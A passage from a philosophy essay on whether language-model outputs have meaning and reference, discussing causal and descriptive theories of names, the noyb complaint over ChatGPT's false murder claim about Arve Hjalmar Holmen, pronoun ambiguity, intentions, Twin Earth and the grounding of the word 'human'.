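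Baggio and Murphy's stronger point is that the causal theory may not cover all of language. It suits names and words for natural kinds, but it's unclear what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to. They accuse Mandelkern and Linzen of inviting readers to generalize from names to words in general.

They still want to check what models output. If a model writes a biography of Peano and the name "Peano" in it has nothing to do with him, then no sentence in it is false of him, not even the claim that he taught in Bologna, when he actually taught in Turin. They suggest that an output can be about Peano even though neither the model nor its words can refer to him, because it has the subject matter it would have had if a person had produced it. On this proposal, the standard for judging the output comes from human language, so a false sentence about Peano is no evidence that anything inside the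 model is about him.

### The man who asked ChatGPT who he was

In August 2024, according to Silicon UK, a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT. The reply described a Norwegian who "gained attention due to a tragic event". According to the reply, two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third.

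noyb (2025), a privacy organization in Vienna, filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with the Norwegian data-protection authority. According to the complaint, Holmen is not famous and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But Trondheim is his hometown, he has three sons, and the gap between two of their ages is close to the one in the reply. noyb argued that the output broke the European Union's requirement that personal data be accurate. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen, and suggested a fine.

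The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's response that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that noyb accepted that ChatGPT, which now searches the web, no longer identifies Holmen as a murderer, but maintained that the false information was still in the system. The Irish regulator had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, although noyb had argued in the complaint that OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model. noyb still lists the case as pending, more than eighteen months after filing it.

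On the causal view, we need to know how the name got into the reply. It might have come from the training text, where Holmen could appear in a school newsletter or a list of race results. The true details are fairly weak evidence of this, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a model might guess it. But the name could also have come from the question. Holmen typed it and meant himself, and on Koch's account a chatbot can take over a name and its referent from a user's message. So the reply can be about Holmen, and make false claims about him, even if nobody had written about him before.

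The descriptive view leads to a less certain conclusion. If the name in the reply refers to whoever committed these crimes, it seems to refer to nobody. According to Afisha Daily's Russian news report *Норвежец пожаловался на создателей ChatGPT*, lawyers searched newspaper archives and found no similar story about anyone else called Holmen. If the name refers to nobody, the reply isn't about Holmen, so it isn't false of him. Worse, if a man in Bergen with a different name had done exactly what the reply describes, the reply would be about him, and most of it would be true.

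Searle's looser version might do better, because Holmen is a Norwegian from Trondheim with three sons and the right name. If these details count for more than the murders, he is the referent. But the murders take up most of the reply, and it's hard to see what would make them count for less. Koch thinks this is a general problem for applying the descriptive view to models, because nothing in the training text marks which facts about Obama belong to the meaning of his name and which are merely true of him. A descriptivist could instead use the descriptions that Holmen's friends and neighbours associate with his name, which would easily pick him out and make the reply false of him. But then what the name refers to in the model's output would depend on other people's use of it, which is most of the causal view.

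This case is also a problem for some versions of the causal view. Gareth Evans thought that a name refers to the main causal source of the information people associate with it. The pond and the prison sentence presumably came from reports of other crimes, so if we look only at the information in the reply, its main source might be several other families. Koch avoids this problem when he adapts Evans's theory to models, because he looks for the source of the information that the writers of the training text associated with the name. None of them thought that Holmen was a murderer, so the invented parts don't count. But Koch's approach works only if somebody had written about Holmen.

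Baggio and Murphy would also call the reply false, because a person who answered Holmen's question in those words would have said something false about him. The comparison has to be with a person answering his question, since a novelist could write the same paragraph without making a claim about anyone. Holmen worried that readers might believe the story, and that worry doesn't depend on whether any of the model's internal states were about him.

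Regulators have disagreed about the related question of whether a model itself contains data about people. In a 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data-protection authority argued that a language model's outputs can contain personal data but the model itself stores none, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relations among them. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and that a model trained on personal data qualifies only if the chance of getting that data back out is insignificant.

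### A name with no bearer

Suppose a user invents Tormod Quillfeather, a lighthouse inspector from Trondheim, and asks a model for a short biography of him. The model might generate one with three sons and a murder conviction, much like the reply Holmen got. But this name originated in the user's message, not in the naming of a real person, so there is nobody for the biography to be wrong about. It can still be inconsistent or depart from the user's description, but no actual family makes it a mistake to list two sons instead of three.

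A real inspector might happen to fit every detail of the biography. On the descriptive view, the name would then refer to him, and the biography would accurately describe his life. This seems wrong, since neither the user nor any writer of the training text had ever heard of him. On the causal view, the match is a coincidence, as when the ants trace out a true sentence. Kripke does allow people to introduce a name by description, and Koch thinks a model could do this too, with users then picking up the name. But someone would have to stipulate that the name is for whoever fits the description, and a person who invents a character isn't doing that.

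Real cases can be less clear. A model might name a character in a story by combining "Arve" from one Norwegian's name with "Holmen" from another's, and a man with that full name might exist. The story isn't about him, because nobody passed the whole name from him to the model. The model may have produced the story the same way it produced the reply about Holmen, by continuing a text with details that seemed likely. If the causal view is right, the reply is false of a real man and the story is fiction because of where the names came from, even if there is no corresponding difference in the model's internal states.

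## Whether an ambiguous "she" needs a speaker's intention to refer

The history of a name may connect "Peano" in a model's output to Peano, but a pronoun doesn't have that kind of history. Nobody's parents gave the word "she" to one particular woman. Its referent changes from sentence to sentence, so something about each occasion has to settle who it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use this example:

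> Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses.

Most readers will assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if Sita can recognize people from far away only with her red glasses on, it's natural to read the second sentence as about Sita. With a different background story, one woman could be wearing the other's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that when a person says the second sentence, it is about whichever woman the speaker meant. If a model outputs it without meaning either woman, nothing determines which one it is about.

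They go on to a much stronger conclusion, which is that nothing a language model outputs has any meaning. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions.

Bender and Koller had also denied that models have communicative intentions, on the grounds that models have no contact with things like coconuts. The point about "she" doesn't depend on contact, because it would apply even to a speaker who knew both women well but somehow meant neither.

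### What the speaker meant and what listeners hear

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an example that counts against the view that "she" refers to whoever a sensible listener would take it to mean. Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see that, so they assume she means a cricket bat, and on that reading what she said is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

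This is good evidence that a speaker's intention can override the listeners' interpretation, but weaker evidence about what happens when there is no intention, because Sita has one. Perhaps the most natural interpretation applies unless a speaker meant something else. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider a version of the case in which Sita can't tell which kind of bat she is looking at, and point out that it would be strange for her to say "A bat is stuck in the window." But a sentence can be strange to say and still have a meaning.

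### From pronouns to every word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model would need intentions to mean something even by words like "human", which aren't ambiguous in the way "she" and "bat" are. A word is just a sound or a string of letters, and the same string could mean anything in some possible language. Conventions give it its meaning in English, and those conventions differ from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. They conclude that a speaker has to be using a particular set of conventions, which requires some beliefs about what the words mean and an intention to express something with them.

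Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply this even to "and". Piantadosi and Hill had argued that words get their meaning from their relations to one another, and "and" is the easiest case for that view because a few rules of inference seem to capture its meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that a model may follow those rules. But an electrical circuit can follow them too, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false", and the circuit doesn't mean "and". The rules give the meaning of "and" only if they apply to statements that already have meaning.

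The intentions a speaker needs don't have to be conscious or deliberate. If they did, small children couldn't mean anything by their words, since they know nothing about conventions. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and what she means by "bat" depends on which concept leads her to say it.

### Why a model might lack these intentions

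Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for their second premise. The software that cuts text into tokens looks for frequent strings of letters, so it often ignores the boundaries between meaningful units. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as about language. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens, so if it has any intention, it is to predict the next one. They contrast the model with Sita, who gives someone directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers that the F train stops near the university, and that belief leads her to say so. A model instead calculates probabilities for the next token and chooses one partly at random.

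Their further argument, that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, holds only for the first step. The model's layers then adjust each vector to its context, so "bat" can end up with different vectors in the two cases, and the vector for "she" might carry more information from "Maya" than from "Sita". Something inside the model may well separate the two readings, then, roughly as Sita's two concepts do for her.

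The point about proteins isn't decisive either, because people's neurons send much the same kind of signal whether they handle speech or balance. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still ask what makes the adjusted vectors about bats or women, and not just about which words tend to go together. Their second premise largely depends on this question, which is the vector grounding problem again.

### Inheriting a name

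Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with externalists such as Mandelkern and Linzen that someone can refer to Peano while knowing nothing true about him. But they argue that Kripke's chain doesn't remove the need for intentions, because joining the chain already requires an intention to keep the name's referent. A student can have this intention without thinking about it, if she gets a concept of Peano from a web page and that concept later leads her to use his name. If she also called her aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept for it.

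Mandelkern and Linzen allowed that some very modest intention might be necessary, such as a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that this intention would not determine whether "she" refers to Sita or Maya. This seems to me the most convincing part of their case. English speakers have used "she" for billions of women, so joining their community does not determine which woman the pronoun refers to.

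Hattiangadi and Schoubye are less convincing about names that many people share. Cappelen and Dever, two other externalists, propose that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a famous boxer is the main source for "Muhammad", then a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. That is a problem if reference depends only on training. But a bank's chatbot would get the customer's name from his message or his file, and on Koch's account it can then use the name to refer to him.

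### Meaning that readers supply

If a model's outputs are meaningless, it's puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by what they call ersatz meaning. Someone who finds the ants' track in the sand naturally reads it as a sentence, and in doing so pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. People do the same with chatbots. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat can. There is no fact about whether the reply concerns the animal or a cricket bat. The user assumes it's the animal, because the reply is relevant and informative only on that reading. A user who took it to be a cricket bat wouldn't be misunderstanding the reply, but they would learn less about mammals.

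This is a reasonable explanation of why the outputs are useful, but it has an awkward result in the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT described as a murderer. If the reply had no meaning, it wasn't a claim about him, so it wasn't false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that readers who treated it as a person's statement might have come to believe something false about him, and that this could harm him. But they can say that the reply itself was wrong, or that a corrected reply would be more accurate, only within the pretence.

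### Words that have a meaning nobody meant

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green rejects the first premise by separating what words mean in a language from what a speaker means by them. If a neighbour points at a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful", she is referring to the wolfhound, but "deerhound" still means deerhound. A model's words can therefore have meaning even though the model doesn't mean anything by them.

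Green uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, in which someone utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not they know what the words mean. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb, and "Mbwa" still refers to dogs. Dust that settled on a counter in the same shapes would not be words, because grammar played no part in forming them. Models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their ordinary meanings.

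Green accepts that this leaves unsettled what some outputs refer to. If the training text uses "Aristotle" both for the philosopher and for the shipping magnate Onassis, the name is ambiguous in the model's output too. The surrounding text will often show which man the name refers to, but sometimes there will be no fact about which man it is. One could say the same about "she". The sentence about the red glasses would then be meaningful English about one woman seeing another, even if nothing determined which of them was wearing the glasses.

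Koch, whom Green was criticizing, replied in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025) that phatic acts need intentions as well, because Austin's definition requires a speaker to utter words *as* belonging to a language. Someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said the word, however good their grammar is. Koch and Green both assume that models have no intentions, so if Koch is right about Austin, models can't perform phatic acts.

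Koch also asks what would connect a name to a particular person on Green's account. Suppose Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" at random, and someone happens to be called that. Koch obviously isn't referring to them, but he sees nothing in Green's account to rule this out, since his grammar is fine. Green might answer that a random noise isn't that person's name, even if it sounds the same. But then Green would need to say what makes a word someone's name, and the obvious answer is its history, which is Koch's own view.

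Koch also rejects the first premise, since on his account a model's training takes the place of the intention Kripke requires. He adds that people need the intention only because they are free to stop using a name as others do, and a model isn't. Even if this is right for names and words for kinds of things, it doesn't help with "she", because a model can follow the established use of the word perfectly and still leave open which woman "she" refers to.

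In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp offers a way to accept part of each side's view by distinguishing meaning that comes from a speaker or writer's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language they use. Human speech has both kinds, while a model's output has only the second, so its meaning is real but differs from ours. On this view, the model's "she" would have its ordinary English meaning, which is enough to suggest a woman or girl but not to determine whether it refers to Sita or Maya.

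### The designers' intentions

Perhaps someone other than the model can supply the intention. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) imagines that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account. Their bank's computer sends a message to "SAMUEL" about shopping for his next car. Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but the message is for the one who filled in a form, because the bank set up its system to write to people who did. Similarly, a thermostat that shows the right temperature displays a truth, because somebody designed it to do that. Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers meant it to give true and relevant answers. A duplicate of ChatGPT that arose by accident, without training on what people wrote, would not be telling anyone truths.

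Wheeler agrees with Koch that the training text has to come from people who meant something by it, but he denies that a model joins their chains of reference. He argues that training uses the text only as data about sequences of words, as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant was saying. As evidence, he cites ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak support because the description repeats public documentation and ChatGPT isn't observing its own workings (as Wheeler recognizes). The description also doesn't settle the disagreement, because Koch accepts that models learn from statistics and argues that this is how they continue people's use of names.

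The designers' purpose, unlike the word's history, can help settle who "she" refers to. Suppose a user describes an afternoon on which Maya wore red glasses and Sita wore none, and asks for a summary. If the summary says that "she" wore red glasses, it is true only if "she" is Maya, and the designers wanted true summaries. But if both women wore red glasses, that purpose is too general to settle which of them "she" is. The bank could write to the right Samuel because he had filled in a form, and nothing similar connects ChatGPT's designers to Sita or Maya.

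Wheeler also thinks ChatGPT handles names more or less as descriptions. That raises the problem with Holmen again, because the description in the reply was mostly of murders he didn't commit.

Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem for appeals to a creator's intentions. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team built an identical model as a chatbot, it would be odd if the same output had a meaning only when it came from the chatbot. I think Wheeler could accept this difference, since a dial made as an ornament doesn't report the temperature even if it happens to point to the right number.

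### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written without believing any of it. A librarian, by contrast, has beliefs and intentions, and can tell a visitor something that isn't in the books. If bibliotechnism is correct, anything meaningful in a model's output must get its meaning from what people wrote, as the accidental photocopies of the Shakespeare biography do.

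Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for photocopies. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Carson meant something by her words and the copier left them as they were. But most of what a model writes is new. (They group Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) with Lederman and Mahowald's paper, as accounts on which a model's output has derived meaning in the way that a copy does.)

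Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences can inherit meaning too. They describe a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before. The program copies each word from somewhere and reliably keeps the form of the original sentence. A program that picked words at random might produce the same sentence by luck, but then the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald think language models are more like the first program, because models trained on text that people can understand produce such text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

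Hattiangadi and Schoubye object with a thought experiment about a language they call English\*. Its sentences look exactly like those of English and occur just as often, but mean completely different things. A model trained on English\* would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to whether text is intelligible.

This objection seems to prove too much, because a photocopier would also make the same marks from a book in English\*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think that this makes photocopies meaningless. Their better objection is that a photocopier leaves the text unchanged, while a model combines words in new ways. If the model makes up the sentence about the glasses, no writer used that "she" to refer to anyone, so it has no earlier reference to inherit.

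### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism has a harder problem with new names. They asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and give some facts about the person. It produced the name "Marion Starlight", for someone born in the 18th century who took part in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, no one had ever used the name for him, so it can't be a copy of an earlier reference. They call this the novel reference problem. In their second example, a model would draw a picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

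They look for human intentions that might explain this, but none satisfies them. The raters in preference tuning can't be essential, because a model without that training could probably do the task too. The user can't be essential either, because a random prompt generator might produce the same request by chance. They consider readers the most promising candidate, but worry that this answer is too permissive. If a kind of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the croak wouldn't be an English word.

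The case is easy to explain if the model has intentions, since it might simply have intended "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald connect this explanation with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is easy to use and makes accurate predictions about a wide range of situations. The hypothesis that someone wants coffee predicts far more than the hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to.

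Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model might then output that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle predict this from the model's weights, but it's far easier to predict it by assuming the model believes Lu is a professor. If interpretationism is correct, the success of such predictions is evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, which would make Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise false. These attitudes would be very modest, requiring neither consciousness nor any particular internal state. On many views, fish and spiders have beliefs too.

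The strength of this evidence depends on whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Most of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. An intention would settle which man is meant, but the text alone doesn't, so the problem is much like the one with "she". One test would be to ask the model who Marion Starlight is. If it consistently answered "Robespierre" and gave his birthplace and profession as Marion Starlight's, the hypothesis that it meant him would help explain its answers. If it said "Saint-Just" half the time, there would be little reason to think it had meant anybody. The same test would work for the woman in the red glasses.

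Under interpretationism, even a model that passed would count as meaning Maya only because of its overall behaviour. No particular state inside the model would have to be about her.

### What each reply gives up

Rejecting the second premise would achieve the most, because the model itself could then mean Maya. But it requires either accepting interpretationism, which many philosophers reject, or solving the vector grounding problem. Wheeler's proposal requires neither, but it makes a sentence's meaning depend on why somebody built the machine that produced it.

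It causes fewer problems to reject the first premise for names and general words, as Green, Koch and Pepp all do in their own ways, while accepting that a pronoun sometimes has no definite referent. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a similar position about new names, on which most of a model's text is meaningful but "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer. Accepting this about pronouns leaves the meaning of a few apparently clear sentences unsettled. That seems acceptable, especially since the text a model is summarizing will often settle who "she" is, and in a story the model made up there is no real woman to be wrong about.

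The lack of a clear referent matters more when a model produces a new claim about two real people. If a hospital used a chatbot to write up an incident, and the report said that the nurse told the doctor she was tired, it might matter a great deal which of them was unfit to work. On this view, there may be no answer unless the notes or the rest of the report supply one. But "nurse", "doctor" and "tired" would keep their ordinary meanings, as would "human" if it appeared in the same sentence.

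## The word "human" and the people no one has written about

If "human" keeps its ordinary meaning in a model's output, it should apply to people no one has ever written about. The history of a name leads back to its bearer, but most people have played no part in the history of the word "human". In ordinary English, the word applies even to a baby born an hour ago whom nobody has yet registered or mentioned in a message. The question is what would make a model's "human" apply to her too.

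### Water on Twin Earth

The best-known account of how a general word covers things nobody has met comes from Putnam's (1975) *The meaning of 'meaning'*. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which has a different liquid, XYZ, in place of water. It is like Earth in almost every other way, and people there even speak English. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same in both places. Once they had analysed the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

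Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when no one on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings about what they call water, yet Oscar's word refers to H2O and his double's refers to XYZ. Putnam concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", since nothing in the two men's minds can account for the difference.

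Putnam explains the reference of "water" by a relation to samples. Someone points at a glass and says that this liquid is called water, assuming that it is the same liquid as most of what other speakers call water. If the glass contains gin, the definition doesn't apply. Otherwise, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the sample. Chemists may need a long time to find out whether it is. If Oscar had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, even though nobody alive at the time could have corrected him.

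The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the resulting theory: a kind word refers to everything with the same sort of internal structure as the samples. If "human" works like this, it covers every creature of the same kind as the people its early users were talking about, including the baby. If a model's concept is about textual traces, it leaves her out. The sentence "Somebody has written about every human" is therefore false on Putnam's account, because of the baby, but it can't be false if humans are just what the text describes.

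Mandelkern and Linzen use the "water" story to support their view about the history of words. They point out that chemists discovered that water was H2O and didn't give the word a new meaning. They also borrow an example from Putnam, who said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His concepts of the two trees were the same, but his word "elm" still referred only to elms, partly because he deferred to people who knew the difference. On this view, a model that couldn't tell a person from a mannequin might still refer to people when it used the word "human".

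### From names to kinds

Koch extends his account of names to words for kinds by building on Kripke, who imagined somebody introducing "gold" for whatever substance almost all the items in a sample are made of. The word then passes from speaker to speaker, as a name does. Introducing a word for a kind takes a slightly different intention from naming a baby, since the word has to cover everything of the same kind as the sample. Koch thinks this difference doesn't matter for models, because they mostly take over words that people introduced long ago. On his view, if pre-training can pass on "Peano" with its referent, it can pass on "tiger" too.

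Koch also includes words for things other than natural kinds. The philosopher Christian Nimtz calls a word a paradigm term if it applies to whatever stands in the right relation to actual samples, and words for things that people make or organize can be paradigm terms too. Sally Haslanger similarly argues that samples can fix a word's reference wherever there are relatively objective types, in society as well as in nature. Koch's examples therefore include "woman", "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball. "Money" will apply to a coin struck tomorrow, for instance, even if no one ever writes about that coin. "Human" isn't among his examples, but it should qualify whether it stands for a species or a social type.

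### Which kind the samples belong to

Any sample belongs to many kinds at once. *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen, 2024) quotes Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny's classic statement of this difficulty. Someone who points at an echidna to introduce a word is also pointing at a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so something has to make the word apply to echidnas and not to all mammals. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because it concerns which kind the sample is meant to be an example of. Ostertag's question of why "water" refers to H2O and not oxygen is closely related.

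The people whom speakers called human belonged to one species, but they were also mammals and persons. Those who appear in a training corpus had also written something or been written about. If "human" refers to members of the species, it covers a baby no one has written about. She is excluded if it refers to those who write or those who are written about. The first of these readings would also include a chatbot that writes posts, and the second would include Sherlock Holmes.

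Many philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, which says that whoever introduces a word for a kind must also have a true description in mind, such as "that animal species". This would exclude Holmes, but Reinikainen thinks it has awkward results. Kripke held that if cats turned out to be demons, we should conclude that cats aren't animals, whereas the hybrid theory implies that there were never any cats. The theory may also lead to a regress, because "animal species" would need a further description to get its own reference. Children learn "dog" before "animal", which suggests that people can refer to a kind before they have a word for the wider category.

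Reinikainen proposes that causes can determine what a word refers to without a description. He borrows the idea of a super-explanatory property, one that explains most of a kind's other common features and why they occur together. A cat's genes and ancestry explain its whiskers, its hunting and arguably even its cuteness, but its whiskers don't explain its ancestry. Being a mammal explains only some of these features. So when someone points at a cat and introduces a word, the word refers to cats, whatever the speaker believes about them. Someone who points at a crowd sees faces, hands and people walking upright, and being human explains more of this than being a mammal or a writer does.

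This answer depends on the features that the speaker could perceive at the time. That isn't a problem for the word "human" in a model's output if the model inherits the word from people, who had already settled which kind it stood for. It is more of a problem for an internal state that training built from text. The features available to the model included spelling, vocabulary and subject matter, and being a writer of English might explain more of those than belonging to a species does. But belonging to the species explains why so much of the text is about food, sleep, children and fear of death. Reinikainen defends his proposal only for observable kinds such as cats and gold, and it doesn't tell us how to weigh spelling against fear of death. On a different proposal, which doesn't rely on perception, an internal state is about whichever kind training selected it to track.

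### "Human" and "person"

Even if "human" stands for a species, philosophers disagree about what makes two creatures members of the same species. Some say it is shared ancestry, while Devitt argues that inner nature also plays a part. Putnam imagined finding animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry. He thought the context would determine whether they were tigers, while Reinikainen thinks they would not be tigers. The same problem arises for the inhabitants of Twin Earth, who speak English but share no ancestors with anyone here. If ancestry decides the matter, they are not human, just as XYZ is not water.

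*Externalism without Essentialism* raises a more general worry that Putnam's judgement about Twin Earth depends on kinds having essences, a strong assumption that scientific classification doesn't support. If so, there may be no fact about whether Oscar's double is human. The baby's case doesn't depend on this, since she has both human ancestry and human genes.

Oscar's double would presumably still be a person. Many philosophers define "person" by mental or moral capacities, as John Locke did in the 1690s. For Locke, a person is a thinking, rational being that can consider itself as the same being at different times and places. He distinguished being a person from being human, and he thought a parrot that could philosophize would be a very rational parrot, not a man.

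A word with that sort of definition doesn't work the way "water" does. It is true of whatever has the capacities, including things quite unlike any sample. A chatbot might qualify one day, and a newborn baby, who can't yet think of herself as lasting through time, seems not to. (Philosophers who want to include her often point to the capacities she will develop.)

In everyday English, people use "human" and "person" interchangeably. Someone who says that nurses are human too means that they have limits and feelings, not that they belong to a particular species. A model that learns to use "human" as its training text does will learn this meaning along with the biological one, and many sentences don't make clear which is meant. The ambiguity is usually harmless because almost every person anyone has met is also a human. But a system that cared about persons in Locke's sense might exclude babies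 and include other chatbots.

### The same text from two planets

An invented example shows how much the theories disagree. In it, two bodies of text match letter for letter by pure coincidence. People on Earth wrote the first, mostly about people. The second comes from a planet where no people have ever lived. Machines there send each other strings of letters to keep their cables in working order, and they never use the strings to talk about anything. An engineer trains a model on each body of text in exactly the same way, so the two models have identical weights, and asks what "human" refers to in each.

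| What "human" depends on | Model trained on the people's text | Model trained on the machines' text |
|---|---|---|
| The word's causal history | Members of the species, including the baby | Nothing |
| A description that goes with the word | Whatever fits, which should include the baby | The same people, if the description has any content |
| Textual traces | People and characters as the text presents them | Characters only |
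| Patterns of word use alone | Nothing | Nothing |

On the causal account, the models are like the two Oscars, who are alike inside but whose words are true of different things. If the machines had used "human" for one another, the second model's word would be true of machines, and most of its output about humans would be false. The descriptive view seems to treat the models alike, since each associates "human" with having legs, needing sleep and so on. But nobody on the machines' planet has ever used "legs" for legs either, so a descriptivist who says the second model's "human" is about us has to explain how any of the words in its description came to be about anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that neither model's output means anything, because neither model intends anything.

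If the causal account is right, nobody could tell which model refers to people by examining the models' weights or behavior. If someone brought the second model to Earth and installed it in a hospital, it would write the same notes and give the same warnings as the first. Whether a model's word has the right history therefore makes no difference to how the model treats patients, so that history can't by itself explain why a model protects people. It does affect what counts as a mistake, because only the first model's claims about humans start out true or false of the patients on the ward.

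The second model wouldn't stay isolated. Once a nurse typed "human" to it, the word in its reply could, on Koch's view, get its reference from her use of it.

### What fiction does to the word

Words can also change their reference without anyone meaning them to. Evans's example was "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and now names an island because European travellers misunderstood the name. This is awkward for Kripke's account, since the travellers intended to use the name as others did. Evans can explain the change, because the island is now the dominant source of the information people associate with the name.

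Real training text includes novels, film scripts and fan fiction alongside biographies and staffing reports. If a model gets much of its information about humans from stories, then on Evans's theory its word "human" might have come to refer to characters instead of people, much as "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island.

This seems unlikely, because a fictional character can't cause anything. Sherlock Holmes never gave anyone information; Arthur Conan Doyle invented him, drawing partly on Joseph Bell, a surgeon who had taught Doyle. Most invented humans are based on real ones whom the author had met or read about. Fiction can leave a model with wrong information, for instance about how common murder is, but Luke was also wrong about Peano and still referred to him. Reinikainen thinks "witch" fails to refer because the people accused of witchcraft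 had nothing in common that made them a distinct kind (unless being treated as a witch counts). Humans do belong to a distinct kind, however many stories there are about them.

A drift towards writers is harder to dismiss, because a writer helps cause every sentence, whether the nurse it describes is real or invented. Koch's version of Evans's theory avoids this drift because it starts from the information the writers had. They learned about humans largely from the people in their lives, through experience or through what others told them.

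We could instead ask where the model's own information comes from. For Koch, that information is data about which words tend to surround a given word. A nurse in a television drama who inspired ten thousand fan stories would then affect the result far more than a real nurse whom one colleague mentioned once. People would still have caused all those stories, but mainly as writers, so the qua problem would return.

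Text from chatbots might be a bigger problem for Evans's theory than fiction is. Suppose chatbots write most of the posts beginning "As a human, I" in some future corpus. On Kripke's theory, the word "human" keeps its old extension because nobody has set out to change it. On Evans's theory, it could gradually come to cover whatever produces such posts. On Koch's version, this would not happen as long as the people whose writing is in the corpus still got most of their information about humans from other people.

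## A chatbot tuned to be accurate and harmless

When a model outputs the word "human", the word's history may make it apply to a newborn baby, but that history doesn't affect how the model treats her. Coelho Mollo and Millière look instead at the internal states that shape what a model does. In the February 2026 version of their paper, first circulated in April 2023, they argue that these states can be about the world regardless of how anyone interprets them, even if the model has learned only from text. Their clearest case is the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

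### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière found researchers using "grounding" for five different connections, which they illustrate with a system's state for "dog". For "nurse", the five would be:

| Kind of grounding | What the state for "nurse" connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Nurses |
| Sensorimotor | A stored image of a nurse, or some other sensory or motor state |
| Relational | States for other words, such as "hospital" and "patient" |
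| Communicative | Another speaker's understanding of "nurse" |
| Epistemic | Entries about nurses in a database |

Only referential grounding matters for their question, because the other kinds of grounding link the state to something that must itself be connected to nurses. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers want to get across, which counts as communicative grounding on this scheme. Two speakers can adjust to each other's use of "nurse", but this connects the word to nurses only if their thoughts are already about nurses.

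Logical words are a partial exception, because the meaning of "and" may consist entirely of its relations to other words. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye would disagree. They pointed out that an electrical circuit can follow the same rules.) "Human" isn't like "and", because it is supposed to be true of things that aren't words.

Rhee agrees that relations among words aren't enough, but objects to treating them as a separate matter. A text-only model is connected to nurses only through such relations, so if its states are about nurses at all, they must have come to be so through those relations.

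### Carrying information, and having that as a job

Coelho Mollo and Millière explain referential grounding using teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about partly by its function. To be grounded, a state must carry information about a thing, and it must have the function of carrying that information because some process selected it for doing so.

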